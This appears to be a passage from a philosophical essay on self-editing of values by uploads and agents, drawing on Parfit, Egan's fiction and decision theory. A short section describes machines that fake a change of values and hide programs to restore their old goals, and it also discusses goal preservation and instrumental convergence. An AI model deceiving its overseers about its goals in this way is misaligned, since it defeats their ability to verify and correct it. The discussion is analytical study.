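| 0.6, 0.4 | 6.9 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 4% |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 9.0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 19% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.86 | 1.75 | 34% |

(The middle columns leave out any rise in output. The last column allows for the fact that a more productive Nadia would spend even longer on mathematics.)

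The largest edit is worthwhile only if passion raises her output by about 34 per cent. That is possible, but she would want good evidence before giving up her friends. The smallest edit sacrifices only 2 per cent of the value of her week and needs a rise of 4 per cent, which is much easier to believe. So the current-value test can allow an agent to strengthen a goal a little, although a series of small edits might leave her with values she would never have agreed to adopt in one step.

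Ruth, the reluctant pianist, is in a better position than Nadia. Suppose she values the piano and her friends equally, and the same formula applies. She has little desire to practise, so she gives the piano one hour and her friends nine, which makes her week worth 2.00 by her own weights. If an edit strengthened that desire until she spent five hours on each, her week would be worth 2.24, even if she played no better than before. An edit that overshot and had her practising for nine hours would leave her no worse off than she is now.

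The agents in the proofs can't be in Ruth's position, because they always do what their utility functions rank highest, while people often fail to do what they value most. An edit that helps someone act on the values she already has can easily pass the current-value test, and this is probably what many people would want from control over their own motives. The test is much harder to pass when the edit changes the values themselves.

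### Wanting a different set of wants

Nadia might also want a passion for mathematics for its own sake, even if she never proves anything new. She may admire people with a consuming interest and wish to be one of them. Everitt and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves. Miller and colleagues acknowledge it as an exception, because an agent that gets utility directly from changing its utility function has an obvious reason to change it.

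Second-order desires like Nadia's are among her present values, so they must count in the current-value test. If Peer values a life of successive passions more than he values any one passion, each new edit can pass the test. His behaviour is then rational, but by a weak standard, because any edit would pass if the agent wanted it strongly enough.

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, offer a stricter standard. In their model, a person must be able to justify a change of preference by making some attribute of the options relevant or irrelevant to her choices, and her successive changes must come from consistent deliberation. They show that people who meet these requirements behave as if they were maximising a meta-preference, roughly a ranking of the preferences they might have. Nadia could say that intellectual difficulty ought to matter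 more to her when she plans an evening. If she made it irrelevant again a week later and couldn't reconcile the two decisions, she would fail the consistency requirement.

Some people have no settled values, so the test can't be applied to them. Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* that someone browsing a film-streaming service probably doesn't have a ranking of everything on it. When she forms one, she gains preferences without giving any up. Preferences can also be inconsistent. Someone who prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe, but doesn't prefer Melville to Goethe, has a reason to change his preferences, and no utility function can represent them until he does.

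Mark, in *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, likes everything, so he can settle few choices about what to value by checking them against his current values. He can rule out a setting that would make him hurt people, because he already objects to that, but he can't decide this way whether to become a chemist or a cellist. An edit that fills a gap in someone's values may not conflict with any value they already hold.

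### Being seen to change

Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. Miller and colleagues consider the case where other people can. They name three conditions that probably account for most cases in which a machine would want to change its utility function. The machine must expect the change to increase its utility as measured by its old function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

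The simplest example is a machine that promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose her niceness is worth 10 to the machine and giving the reward would reduce that by 3. Once Alice has been nice, the machine gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can foresee this, so she is mean, and the machine gets nothing. If the machine visibly alters itself to hate breaking promises, Alice can trust it, so she is nice and it ends up with 7 by its original values.

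An upload might have similar reasons to let others inspect an edit. In the earlier example, a man has no interest in music, but his wife plays the piano. If he only pretends to love it, she may notice and be hurt. If he edits himself and shows her the change, he may get the happier marriage he wanted by accepting a new love of the piano.

Visibly changing its own values doesn't always benefit an agent. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent who edits its values so that it would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80, but if both agents make this edit, both get nothing. Being known to be honest can also hurt an agent. Suppose a machine has to defend a castle that may be weak or strong, and everyone knows it cannot lie. It would announce that a strong castle is strong, so if it stays silent, its enemies will know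 that the castle is weak and destroy it. If the machine were known to lie, its enemies would be unsure how strong the castle was and might only raid the fields.

The agent would often do even better by only pretending to change its values. Miller and colleagues therefore expect others to demand evidence that is hard to fake, and to worry that the agent has hidden a program that will later restore its old values. They also describe a machine that starts out loving paperclips but hates them after two bargains, because it judges the second bargain by the values it acquired in the first.

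Some bargains are disturbing even though they pass the current-value test. Self-Aware Systems gives the examples of a very poor machine that accepts payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products, and of a defeated military machine that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Similarly, an upload that couldn't pay for its computing time might have to sell its taste in music. The edit would pass the test because being switched off with its taste intact would be worse. The test only compares the options the agent has, and someone else may have made sure they are all bad.

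### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler question whether agents have to judge changes to their goals by the goals they have now. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. But they argue that dropping a goal is not in itself irrational if rationality only requires taking suitable means to the goals one has.

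*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* includes an example that a critic simplifies in an online discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants a blue wall. She seems to pursue the goal for as long as she has it.

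The critic replies that there is such a moment, when Marian decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, yet she lets the goal go. The defence is that her failure to finish the wall doesn't matter by the goals she has by then, because she has already abandoned this one.

Who is right depends on what Marian wants. If her mother is coming to stay and loves blue, Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she herself still cares about it tomorrow. In that case the critic is right, and Marian should press the button. Gandhi's objection to murder is similar, because he wants to avoid killing people even if he later stops objecting to it.

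Other desires can be lost without harm. Ronya, another character in the discussion, has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. If she wanted cake only on the assumption that she would still want it when it was offered, she has lost nothing. Many hobbies are probably like this. Somebody who loves chess may not mind the thought of loving gardening instead in ten years, although he would very much mind the thought of no longer loving his daughter.

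This distinction helps explain Peer's way of life. If he cares about table legs only while they interest him, he can replace them with another passion without failing by his own standards. The chess robot couldn't give up chess in this way, because it wants there to be as much chess as possible, even if it later comes to like something else.

### Giving the later outlook some weight

People often make choices knowing that their values will change anyway. Strohmaier and Messerli ask how a student should choose a course if it will change which career she prefers. If she considers only what she wants at eighteen, she may spend forty years in a job she no longer wants.

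Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose an economic model in which people choose their worldviews, the outlooks by which they judge their experiences. When someone considers a new outlook, she predicts what she would do if she held it, and values the result, x, as

λU_now(x) + (1 − λ)U_later(x)

U_now is the value of x by her present outlook, and U_later is its value by the outlook she would then have. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives her present outlook. If λ is 1, she applies the current-value test, and if it is 0, she judges entirely by the outlook she expects to have, as the hedonistic chess player does. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that sets this balance mindset flexibility.

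Without her largest edit, Nadia's week is worth 2.24. With it, the result is worth 1.75 by her present weights and 2.86 by the new ones. On this formula, she will make the edit if λ is below about 0.56, so she could make it even while giving her present values slightly more than half the weight.

An obvious objection is that the model favours people who are easily pleased. An outlook that finds every life perfect always scores highest on U_later. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues work through a case in which people can mix two outlooks, one of which yields more satisfaction whatever they do. Anyone who gives the anticipated outlook any weight ends up with the more satisfied one, sometimes after passing through several mixtures.

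Giving enough weight to the present can prevent some of these changes. Bernheim and colleagues prove that if λ is high enough, a person will keep her outlook as long as she values her favourite way of living more than she would under any other outlook. A contented hermit therefore won't adopt an outlook that would make him long for parties, but he might still adopt one that would make him think even more highly of solitude, and of everything else as well. The model is best defended as a description of how people adapt, often sensibly, to changes they expect, and Nadia can't learn from it what λ ought to be.

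In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people should treat a choice that may change their values rather like a group decision, with their past, present and future selves as the members. Each self's values get some weight, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected total.

Giving weight to past selves can change whether an agent should edit its values. If Nadia gives half the weight to her present self and half to her future self, the largest edit scores 2.31, more than the 2.24 she would get without it. But if she has valued mathematics and friends equally for years, and gives her past self 20 per cent of the weight and the other two 40 per cent each, the edit scores 2.19 and she should refuse it.

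A past self may deserve some say if it gave up a great deal for something that is still unfinished. If Nadia spent her twenties keeping a friendship going through illness and quarrels, she might reasonably feel that she shouldn't throw it away just because a new setting would stop her minding the loss. By contrast, Strohmaier and Messerli mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grew up to prefer working as a tax accountant, and nobody thinks the accountant owes it to the child to become a firefighter.

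A more serious difficulty is that Pettigrew and Bernheim both add up numbers from different sets of values. Nothing so far guarantees that a point on the edited Nadia's scale is worth the same as a point on the present Nadia's. Doubling all the edited Nadia's numbers would make the edit look far more attractive without changing her preferences.

The usual approach is to look for something both selves care about equally. If avoiding a week of toothache matters to Nadia just as much before and after the edit, she can use it to put the two scales in the same units. This should work fairly well for a small edit, but it would work badly for Inoshiro, whose final outlook in *Diaspora* changed the significance of nearly everything, including pain.

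### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

All these methods assume that Nadia can estimate how good her edited life would be. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that this is impossible for some changes. One of Paul's examples is becoming a vampire, because you can't know what it is like until you have done it, and doing it will also change what you care about. Paul thinks that having a first child is often like this. Parents-to-be try to imagine the life ahead and decide whether they would like it, but they lack the experience to imagine it properly.

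Gandhi can decide without knowing how it would feel to enjoy killing, because he knows that people would die. Paul's argument has force only when much of the change's value lies in what the new life would feel like. That is true for Peer, who would take up woodwork for the sake of loving it, but less so for Nadia if she mainly wants to prove theorems.

Critics of Paul reply that people considering a change can ask those who have already made it. Someone who has never had children can find out how satisfied parents are, adjust for how she differs from them, and estimate how satisfied she would be, as she would in any other uncertain decision. Paul answers that other people's reports can't show her what the experience would be like for her, and that letting statistics settle such a personal matter would mean setting aside her own point of view. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants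 to discover what the new life is like and what new preferences it will give her.

An upload could get much better evidence than a prospective parent can. If Nadia could justify creating an edited copy of herself, she could run it for a month and then ask how it felt. The copy's experience would be relevant to hers because it would have her memories and, apart from the edit, her brain. But the copy might approve of the edit only because its values had changed, just as a copy of Gandhi that had taken the pill might recommend it. Nadia should therefore ask the copy what its days are like, whom it has seen and what it has given up, and judge the answers by her own values. She should give much less weight to the copy's opinion of the edit.

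Even a truthful copy may be unable to describe the experience. Nadia could then try the edit herself for a week, as Yatima tried the borrowed outlook in *Diaspora*. But when the week ended, she might want only to have the edit back, as Carver did after his three days.

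## Who controls the settings after the change

A person who tries an edit for a week has to decide at the end whether to keep it, and by then the edit may have changed what she wants. In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), Peer lives with this problem for thousands of years. His exoself, or supervising software, gives him a new passion at random every few decades. During his woodwork phase he has 162,329 table legs in a warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He knows that his exoself will probably end his interest before he gets there, yet he doesn't switch off the timer that triggers the change.

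An agent that cared only about the number of table legs would do so at once.

Peer can give his exoself orders in the middle of a passion. In the chapter about his woodwork, his partner, Kate, lets the wind drown out his voice, and he gets round this by instructing the exoself silently. The exoself might still block changes to the timer while a passion lasts, just as a time-locked safe can't be opened early, even by its owner.

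Or perhaps the exoself protects Peer's approval of the whole arrangement, so that he is always willing to let each new passion end. Peer does protect some of his values from his later edits. His interest in Kate is one of these invariants, but Egan doesn't list the others in that chapter.

The text best supports a simpler answer, that Peer loves making table legs but won't give up everything else for it. When Kate sends for him, he looks wistfully at his timber but goes. When she tells him to choose his interests more carefully, he replies that the scheme is perfect, partly because it never leaves him stuck on one thing forever. He would like to finish his 200,000 legs, but he is relaxed about leaving them undone. His software may be what makes him so relaxed, and after seven thousand years Peer himself might find it hard to tell whether it is.

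### Ways of tying oneself to the mast

An upload whose new passion felt more like an addiction would not give it up so calmly. She would need to arrange beforehand for something to stop her, as Ulysses did. In the *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, so he can listen but can't steer towards them.

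The social theorist Jon Elster has written about such cases since the 1970s. As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek explains, Elster holds that a person binds herself when she acts now to remove at least one of her later options without adding any. Elster doubts that anyone can choose against her own preference at the moment of choice, so in his view Ulysses can't rely on a firm resolution to sail past. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster adds gentler methods, such as making an option more expensive, delaying it, or keeping oneself from knowing that it exists. Ruth, the reluctant pianist, could use any of these, for example by erasing her memory of where to find the setting for the piano.

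The simplest safeguard is a time limit, which ends an edit unless somebody extends it. This protects Ruth if she keeps putting off undoing the edit, but not if she wants more of it, because she could extend the limit herself if she had access to it. Even without access, she might use the week to do something irreversible, such as selling her flat to buy a concert grand. She could also let the edit expire and then buy another, as Carver did in "Axiomatic". A compulsory month without the edit would at least let her make that decision with her original values.

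Peer's random timer gives him no date to prepare for, which makes it harder to evade than a fixed one. The cost is that it sets no maximum. If a passion had a 1 in 30 chance of ending each year, it would last 30 years on average, but about one in twenty would last more than 90. (With a timer like that, Peer would also be wrong to think, as he does, that his next passion is overdue.)

An invariant stops later edits from removing a value, but it may not stop the later self from neglecting it. Peer's interest in Kate has survived his passions for mathematics, opera and woodwork. Yet he hasn't met her for almost a decade, and while he works he lets her reach him only through a noticeboard in his workshop. He could protect an evening a week with her instead, but if he were keen enough on woodwork, he might spend the evening talking about that.

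A backup preserves the old settings even if nobody remembers them. The edited Ruth could delete hers, so Ruth should leave it with a friend before the edit. But the edited Ruth could still delay the restoration until her friend is reluctant to do it, because restoring the old Ruth would erase all her memories since the edit. After ten years, that would include her memories of every friendship she had made in that time, and the friend would rightly hesitate.

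Ruth could instead give an unedited copy of herself a veto over further edits. If the copy were paused between requests, its values wouldn't drift. But it would know only what the edited Ruth told it, and she would know better than anyone which arguments and lies would persuade it. A copy that kept running could check what she told it, but its own experiences would change its values too.

Shulman suggests a way for two distrustful governments to inspect each other, and the same method would make such a guard harder to fool. Each side would supply copied inspectors to joint teams, which would regularly be reset to a saved state. Any inspector could raise the alarm alone, and all messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The method would be elaborate for keeping one woman from playing the piano too much, and it might take many people.

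Non-conscious software would be a cheaper guard, and nobody could bribe it or make it feel sorry for them. Near the end of *Permutation City*, Paul Durham, an upload who founded a civilisation inside a simulated universe, has six hours to move it to a new one because the old one is collapsing. The other citizens leave a program running to watch him and take over if he fails. The program is also inflexible. Maria, a programmer, hesitates in the last seconds because Durham is still in danger. She knows that the program won't let her stop the launch and start again, and the others leave without her.

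A determined Ruth would look for something the guard doesn't measure. If the guard limited her desire to play the piano, she could reduce her desire to see her friends instead, and play just as often.

Ruth can strengthen any of these safeguards by making it harder for her to undo later. But if she can't undo a safeguard while she is obsessed, she also won't be able to undo it when she has a good reason to.

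### Which Ulysses should the crew obey?

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes a question to discuss with graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Before the Sirens sing, he orders them to keep him tied up, and during the song he orders them to let him go. The usual answer is that they should trust the first order because the song clouds his judgement.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, accepts that answer for Ulysses, and for a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Parfit then describes a case in which nobody's judgement is impaired. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically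 unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists, and that the man asking her to revoke the document is only his later self. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it.

Parfit says most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them. The husband now releases his wife from her promise to him. But Parfit thinks she might reasonably still feel bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married, and in a sense he is gone. Similarly, if she had promised a dying friend to help his children, nobody could release her from that promise after his death.

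Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that this argument undermines itself. If the older man is so separate from the younger one that he can't cancel the promise, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Parfit himself holds that a person can't bind a separate self by a promise. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed in twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. And if her husband's change of mind counts as his death, she is his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent.

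An upload could avoid some of these difficulties by giving the wife's job to a program or a sleeping copy, since neither would change over the years. But Beck's main objection would remain, so it seems better to ask what authority a person's earlier decisions have over her later ones without assuming that she has become somebody else.

The earlier Ruth has a reasonable case. She accepted the edit on certain terms, such as reversing it if she stopped seeing her friends. The later Ruth got her passion through that agreement and now wants to drop the inconvenient part. The earlier Ruth also predicted that the later Ruth would ask to keep the edit, so the request by itself gives a guard no new reason to grant it. Similarly, Ulysses' order to untie him gives his crew no new reason to do so, because he told them beforehand that he would give it.

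The later Ruth, on the other hand, knows what the new life is like and is the one who has to live it. The prologue of *Permutation City* shows how badly an earlier self can treat a later one. Durham, at this point still flesh and blood, has made four Copies (Egan's word for uploads) of himself for an experiment, and all four shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking. Before waking the fifth, he pays somebody to disable the emergency exit that software standards require every Copy to have. The Copy pulls the release lever and finds a note in which Durham hopes he will accept the situation with dignity. He recognises the reasoning as his own and is ashamed of it. Durham can think of this as strength of will, but in the Copy's view only the Copy has to be strong, while Durham remains outside with his flat, his money and his girlfriend.

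The earlier self's authority seems greatest when an edit damages judgement or when other people have relied on a promise. If the Russian had promised the land to the peasants, and they had built houses on it, he would owe it to them even if his ideals had changed. If the decision affects only Ruth's own life and she is thinking clearly, the later Ruth has the better claim, although a guard could fairly make her wait a few months and ask again.

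It may be hard to tell whether Ruth is thinking clearly after the edit. She might reason as well as ever, but from a new belief about how much music matters. A smoker's craving, by contrast, interferes with his reasoning, and he may well admit it.

### Drift and lock-in

Even if an upload controls every edit herself, a series of small edits can leave her with values she never wanted. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the writer Scott Alexander (2012) illustrates this with a new version of the story about Gandhi and the pill that would make him a murderer. Each pill now reduces Gandhi's reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent and comes with a million dollars. Gandhi takes the pill because it will hardly change his behaviour and he could save lives by giving the money to charity.

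Suppose Gandhi decides that he can safely take five pills, which reduce his commitment to pacifism to 95 per cent. When somebody offers him a sixth, he will decide as someone who cares slightly less about pacifism. If each new Gandhi is comfortable with a drop of five percentage points from his current level, this one will accept 90 per cent, the next will accept 85, and eventually he will be killing people.

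The same thing could happen to Nadia, who divides ten free hours a week between mathematics and her friends. Suppose she raises the weight she gives to mathematics from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.75, and then to 0.9, each time lowering the weight she gives to her friends to match. By the values she holds just before each edit, the three edits make her week about 2, 4 and 2 per cent worse. A small rise in her mathematical output could make up for each loss. But by her original values, her final week is 22 per cent worse than the one she started with.

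Gandhi could safely refuse even the first pill, but he would give up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly matters. Alexander proposes a fixed stopping point. Gandhi could swear to take exactly five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, Gandhi will want to make the same arrangement at 90 per cent instead, so the friend must hold him to the original one.

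Alexander explains why even an arbitrary stopping point can work, using the example of a computer game he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it. But if he expects that breaking this limit will lead him to break every later one, he is choosing between stopping now and playing all night, so he turns off the computer.

The stopping point also has to be definite. Late in *Permutation City*, Peer and Kate slow themselves down to find out whether their vanished neighbours, the people of Durham's civilisation, will ever return. They agree to continue until both are convinced they have waited long enough. After more than a hundred trillion years by their neighbours' clock, Peer reaches out to stop, but Kate catches his wrist and asks why they should bother stopping.

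An upload could check her values much more precisely than Gandhi could, by comparing them with a saved copy. She would have to compare the result of each proposed edit with the original. If she compared it only with last month's version, twenty edits could reduce a value from 100 per cent to nothing, even with a limit of five percentage points per edit.

Nadia may have reason to mind if her values drift, even if every version of her is content. *The Politics of the Self* argues that people at one stage of life care about the other stages. They regret what they did years ago and care about what they will do years from now, so stable desires and commitments are an important good for them. Nadia's old promise to visit a sick friend would be worth very little if her values changed every month.

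But a limit that prevents all drift would also prevent her from learning. Suppose the Russian abandoned his plan because he learned that his estates would go to a corrupt official instead of the peasants. If his wife kept her promise to the letter, she would refuse him as firmly as if he had merely grown fond of money. Such lock-in can be worse than drift, because a person who has drifted may still be able to change again. In *Diaspora*, Inoshiro chose an outlook that made any change of mind impossible.

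Nadia could guard against both dangers by making some edits slower than others. She might let herself reduce her passion for mathematics at any time, but increase it only after waiting a year and getting a friend's agreement. A former drinker who had edited away the desire for alcohol would want a long wait before anyone could restore it. Neither arrangement is foolproof, since a bad idea can survive a year's wait, but both leave the later self a way to correct a mistake.

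### Other people's hands on the controls

Whoever owns the computer that runs an upload may be able to change the upload's motives. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people could do this with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Unlike an ordinary drug, a digital one would not have to enter a body or wear off. Giving it would require only permission to edit the upload's data, and the upload might be unconscious when it happened.

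Employers could have strong reasons to do this. Shulman describes groups of related emulations, which he calls superorganisms, whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A firm could delete each copy of a worker as soon as it finished a short task, or the members could agree to be deleted after a limited time. Either way, the group's values would drift very little, because no copy would run long enough for its values to change much.

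Shulman expects groups of uploads that accept deletion to outcompete workers who object to it. If copying became cheap, wages could fall until they barely covered the cost of the computers, and even a small productivity advantage could decide who could afford to keep running. Owners would then face pressure to adopt edits that raised output, even at some risk of insanity or altered values. A country that banned such edits might fall behind one that allowed them.

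The same methods could lock in a whole society's values. Shulman imagines a police force and army of copies with identical loyalties, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. A fresh copy would replace each member after a short period of work, so none would grow disillusioned. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship. A dictator who had one would worry much less than dictators do today that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

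The members of a superorganism might all consent, but their consent could mean very little. If an employer edits a clerk so that she is happy to be deleted at the end of the workday, her agreement shows only that the edit worked. For her consent to count, she must at least agree before the edit, when she understands it and can realistically refuse. If the employer will switch her off unless she accepts, she has about as much choice as the man in Egan's "The Walk", who can accept an implant or die without it.

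Instead of editing anyone, an employer could find a person who already doesn't mind deletion and copy her ten million times. Each copy would be sincere, and nobody would have tampered with her values. This seems much less objectionable than editing a reluctant clerk. But if the ten million later voted on whether deletion should be legal, their unanimous support would be little more than one woman's opinion, which the employer had picked because it was convenient.

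A rule that nobody may alter an upload without its prior consent would prevent the crudest abuses, but only if the upload could find out what its owner had done and had some way to object. In *Permutation City*, Durham shuts down part of the fifth Copy's simulated body while the Copy sleeps, to save time. The Copy is furious when he finds out, and asks whether Durham wants him to go on cooperating. Durham needs him for the experiments and promises not to do it again. The Copy can bargain only because he can refuse to help. If Durham had been able to increase the Copy's willingness overnight, the Copy would have woken eager to begin and would not have wanted to refuse.

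## Whether satisfying a self-made desire makes a life go well

An employer who edits a worker's mind overnight so that he loves his job has wronged him, even if he wakes up cheerful. Peer set up the software that gives him his passions, so nobody has wronged him in this way. But is a life of making table legs good for him? This is a question about what philosophers call well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life can be admirable or useful to others without going well in this sense.

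### Three views of a contented woodworker

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

A hedonist would think Peer is doing very well, as long as he enjoys his woodwork, even though software arranged for him to enjoy it. Parfit prefers a version of hedonism on which the pleasures of reading a tragedy and quenching a thirst have no feeling in common, only that people want these experiences while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. On Parfit's version, Freud's clear-headed hours were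 better for him than euphoric ones would have been.

A desire theorist would also rate Peer's life highly. He wants to make table legs and makes them, and his only likely disappointment is that he will stop before he reaches 200,000.

An objective-list theorist would rate Peer's life less highly. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. Peer has a skill and uses it, but he learns little, has no children with him and neglects his closest companion. Parfit also gives aesthetic pleasure in something ugly as an example of a possible bad, so if the table legs are ugly, Peer's delight in them might even make his life go worse.

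People who lack direct control over their own minds can't easily exploit these differences. Someone who wants to be happy usually has to find work, friends or a hobby that suits her. An upload could meet both the hedonist's and the desire theorist's standards for a good life by changing only itself, which is why philosophers' odder test cases matter here.

### The red tree and the harmless addiction

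In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) imagines someone painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red, then giving a woman a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her new desire is satisfied as soon as she has it, but it is hard to believe that the pill has made her better off.

In Parfit's example, a man feels sorry for a sick stranger, wants the stranger to recover and never hears of him again. The stranger's recovery doesn't make the man's own life go better, so Parfit considers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. That theory would exclude the desire about the tree. But a second pill could make the woman passionately glad that she was born on a Tuesday. That desire is about her own life, and satisfying it seems to do her just as little good.

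Parfit's own test case is an addiction. Someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you leave it unmet for an hour. You have ample supplies, so you never have to wait that long. The doses feel like nothing in particular, and you spend the rest of each day as you did before.

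Suppose well-being is the sum of a person's satisfied desires minus the frustrated ones, with stronger desires counting for more. If each morning's satisfied craving has a strength of 10, then forty years of them (about 14,600) add 146,000 to your total. You would also rather not be an addict. If that wish has a strength of 4 and is frustrated every day, it subtracts 58,400. The net gain is 87,600, which implies that the injection made your life much better. Parfit finds this incredible, and so will most readers. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues more generally that desire theorists need some principle for combining satisfactions, and that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for them.

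Parfit rejects the easiest repair, which is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony desperately wants the agony to stop, and would much rather not have the desire. Ignoring that desire would imply that her agony is not bad for her.

### Counting only desires about a whole life

To fix the theory, Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. In his addiction example, you would prefer not to become an addict, and you would later regret having become one. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you already considered them when you formed that preference.

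Parfit has another reason for this repair, and it applies to anyone who might live as long as an upload. Suppose he could have either fifty superb years or an endless life that is only just worth living. If a superb year is worth 100 and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the greater total value after 5,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe it would be the better life, however long it lasted, and he expects he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he got.

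Ruth's edit passes this test easily. Before the edit, she wants a life with more music, and if all goes well, she is still glad of it afterwards. Peer's edits pass too, since he approves of living through one passion after another, both as a general plan and while absorbed in woodwork.

The repair fails, though, if the editor also changes how the person feels about her life as a whole. If Parfit's drug also made the addict delighted to be an addict whenever she reflected on her life, a theorist applying the global test would have to decide which preferences count when a choice would change them. Parfit discusses a milder example, an evening that he could spend either at a party or at home with *King Lear*. He might be glad of whichever he chose, and he suggests that the better evening is the one in which he would have the stronger preference fulfilled. By that rule, a woman who would mildly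 prefer to stay clean, but would adore being an addict, is better off as an addict. To get this result, the editor only has to change one more desire, as Peer's software may have done.

Another repair restricts which kind of desire counts. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, where a person is disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Parfit's original addict may want the drug only in the behavioural sense, and the same may be true of the Parkinson's patients who sorted buttons. But Peer is genuinely attracted to woodwork. Heathwood's distinction can rule out an edit that installs a bare compulsion, but not one that installs a complete, heartfelt passion.

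### Making desires in order to satisfy them

Perhaps the problem is creating a new desire at all. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) builds on the political philosopher Brian Barry's 1989 suggestion that a desire theorist could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz calls this the reactive view. On the opposing, proactive view, a person gains whenever she acquires a new desire that will be satisfied.

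The proactive view is more plausible than the red tree example makes it seem. If you introduce a friend to a dish or hobby and she comes to love it, you seem to have done her good. Someone who cares about almost nothing, as Mark did for eighteen years in *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, seems to be missing a great deal. A newborn has no desires about the next eighty years, yet dying would deprive it of something.

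The main attraction of the reactive view is that desires are supposed to set a target for the world. Choosing a desire because the world already matches it looks like cheating, like moving the furniture to make your belief about where it is true.

Dietz shows that this thought is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. The hypnosis itself may not benefit her, but once she wants the book, getting it seems to. If so, the hypnosis and the book together leave her with one more benefit than she would otherwise have had, which the reactive view was meant to rule out.

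Fehige's solution is antifrustrationism, the doctrine that a satisfied desire is exactly as good as no desire, while a frustrated one is bad. On this view, the hypnotist gives the woman a desire, and the bookseller who satisfies it only returns her to where she started. The doctrine has implications that are very hard to accept. A perfectly satisfied life would be no better than never having been born, and a single disappointment would make it worse. If Peer stopped now, the 37,671 legs he never got round to making would alone make his life worse than never having lived.

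A theorist could instead disregard desires that were caused in the wrong way, such as by hypnosis. But then owning the book does the woman no good, even when she longs for it. For uploads, this rule would also mean that Ruth gains nothing from playing the piano if a direct edit gave her the desire to play, but gains a lot if a good teacher gave her the same desire.

Dietz considers a proposal on which the benefit of satisfying a new desire depends on the perspective from which it is judged. It doesn't count for someone whose present choice will determine whether the desire exists, but it counts for everyone else. While Peer is deciding whether to take up woodwork, the pleasure of satisfying his future desire gives him no reason to do so. A friend who knows that Peer will make the edit anyway can still benefit him by ordering a lathe, and once Peer loves woodwork, each table leg he makes benefits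 him.

This gives sensible advice, but Dietz finds the theory behind it strange, because how well Peer's life goes would depend on who was judging it and when. The theory also gives the wrong result where protection matters most. When an employer edits a clerk against her will, only the employer controls whether the new desire exists. The theory therefore implies that the employer should deny that the edit benefits her, while the clerk herself should accept that it does.

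Dietz also discusses the philosopher Dale Dorsey's case of an athlete who dreams of Olympic success but will probably have a mixed career. He could take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily achieve. Dorsey grants that the pill would raise the athlete's well-being, but thinks the athlete's own good still gives him no reason to take it. Dietz replies that these two claims conflict. If taking the pill would be a tragedy for the athlete, that is surely because he would be worse off. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a more drastic pill, which would make a happy person abandon her career and loved ones in return for greater satisfaction.

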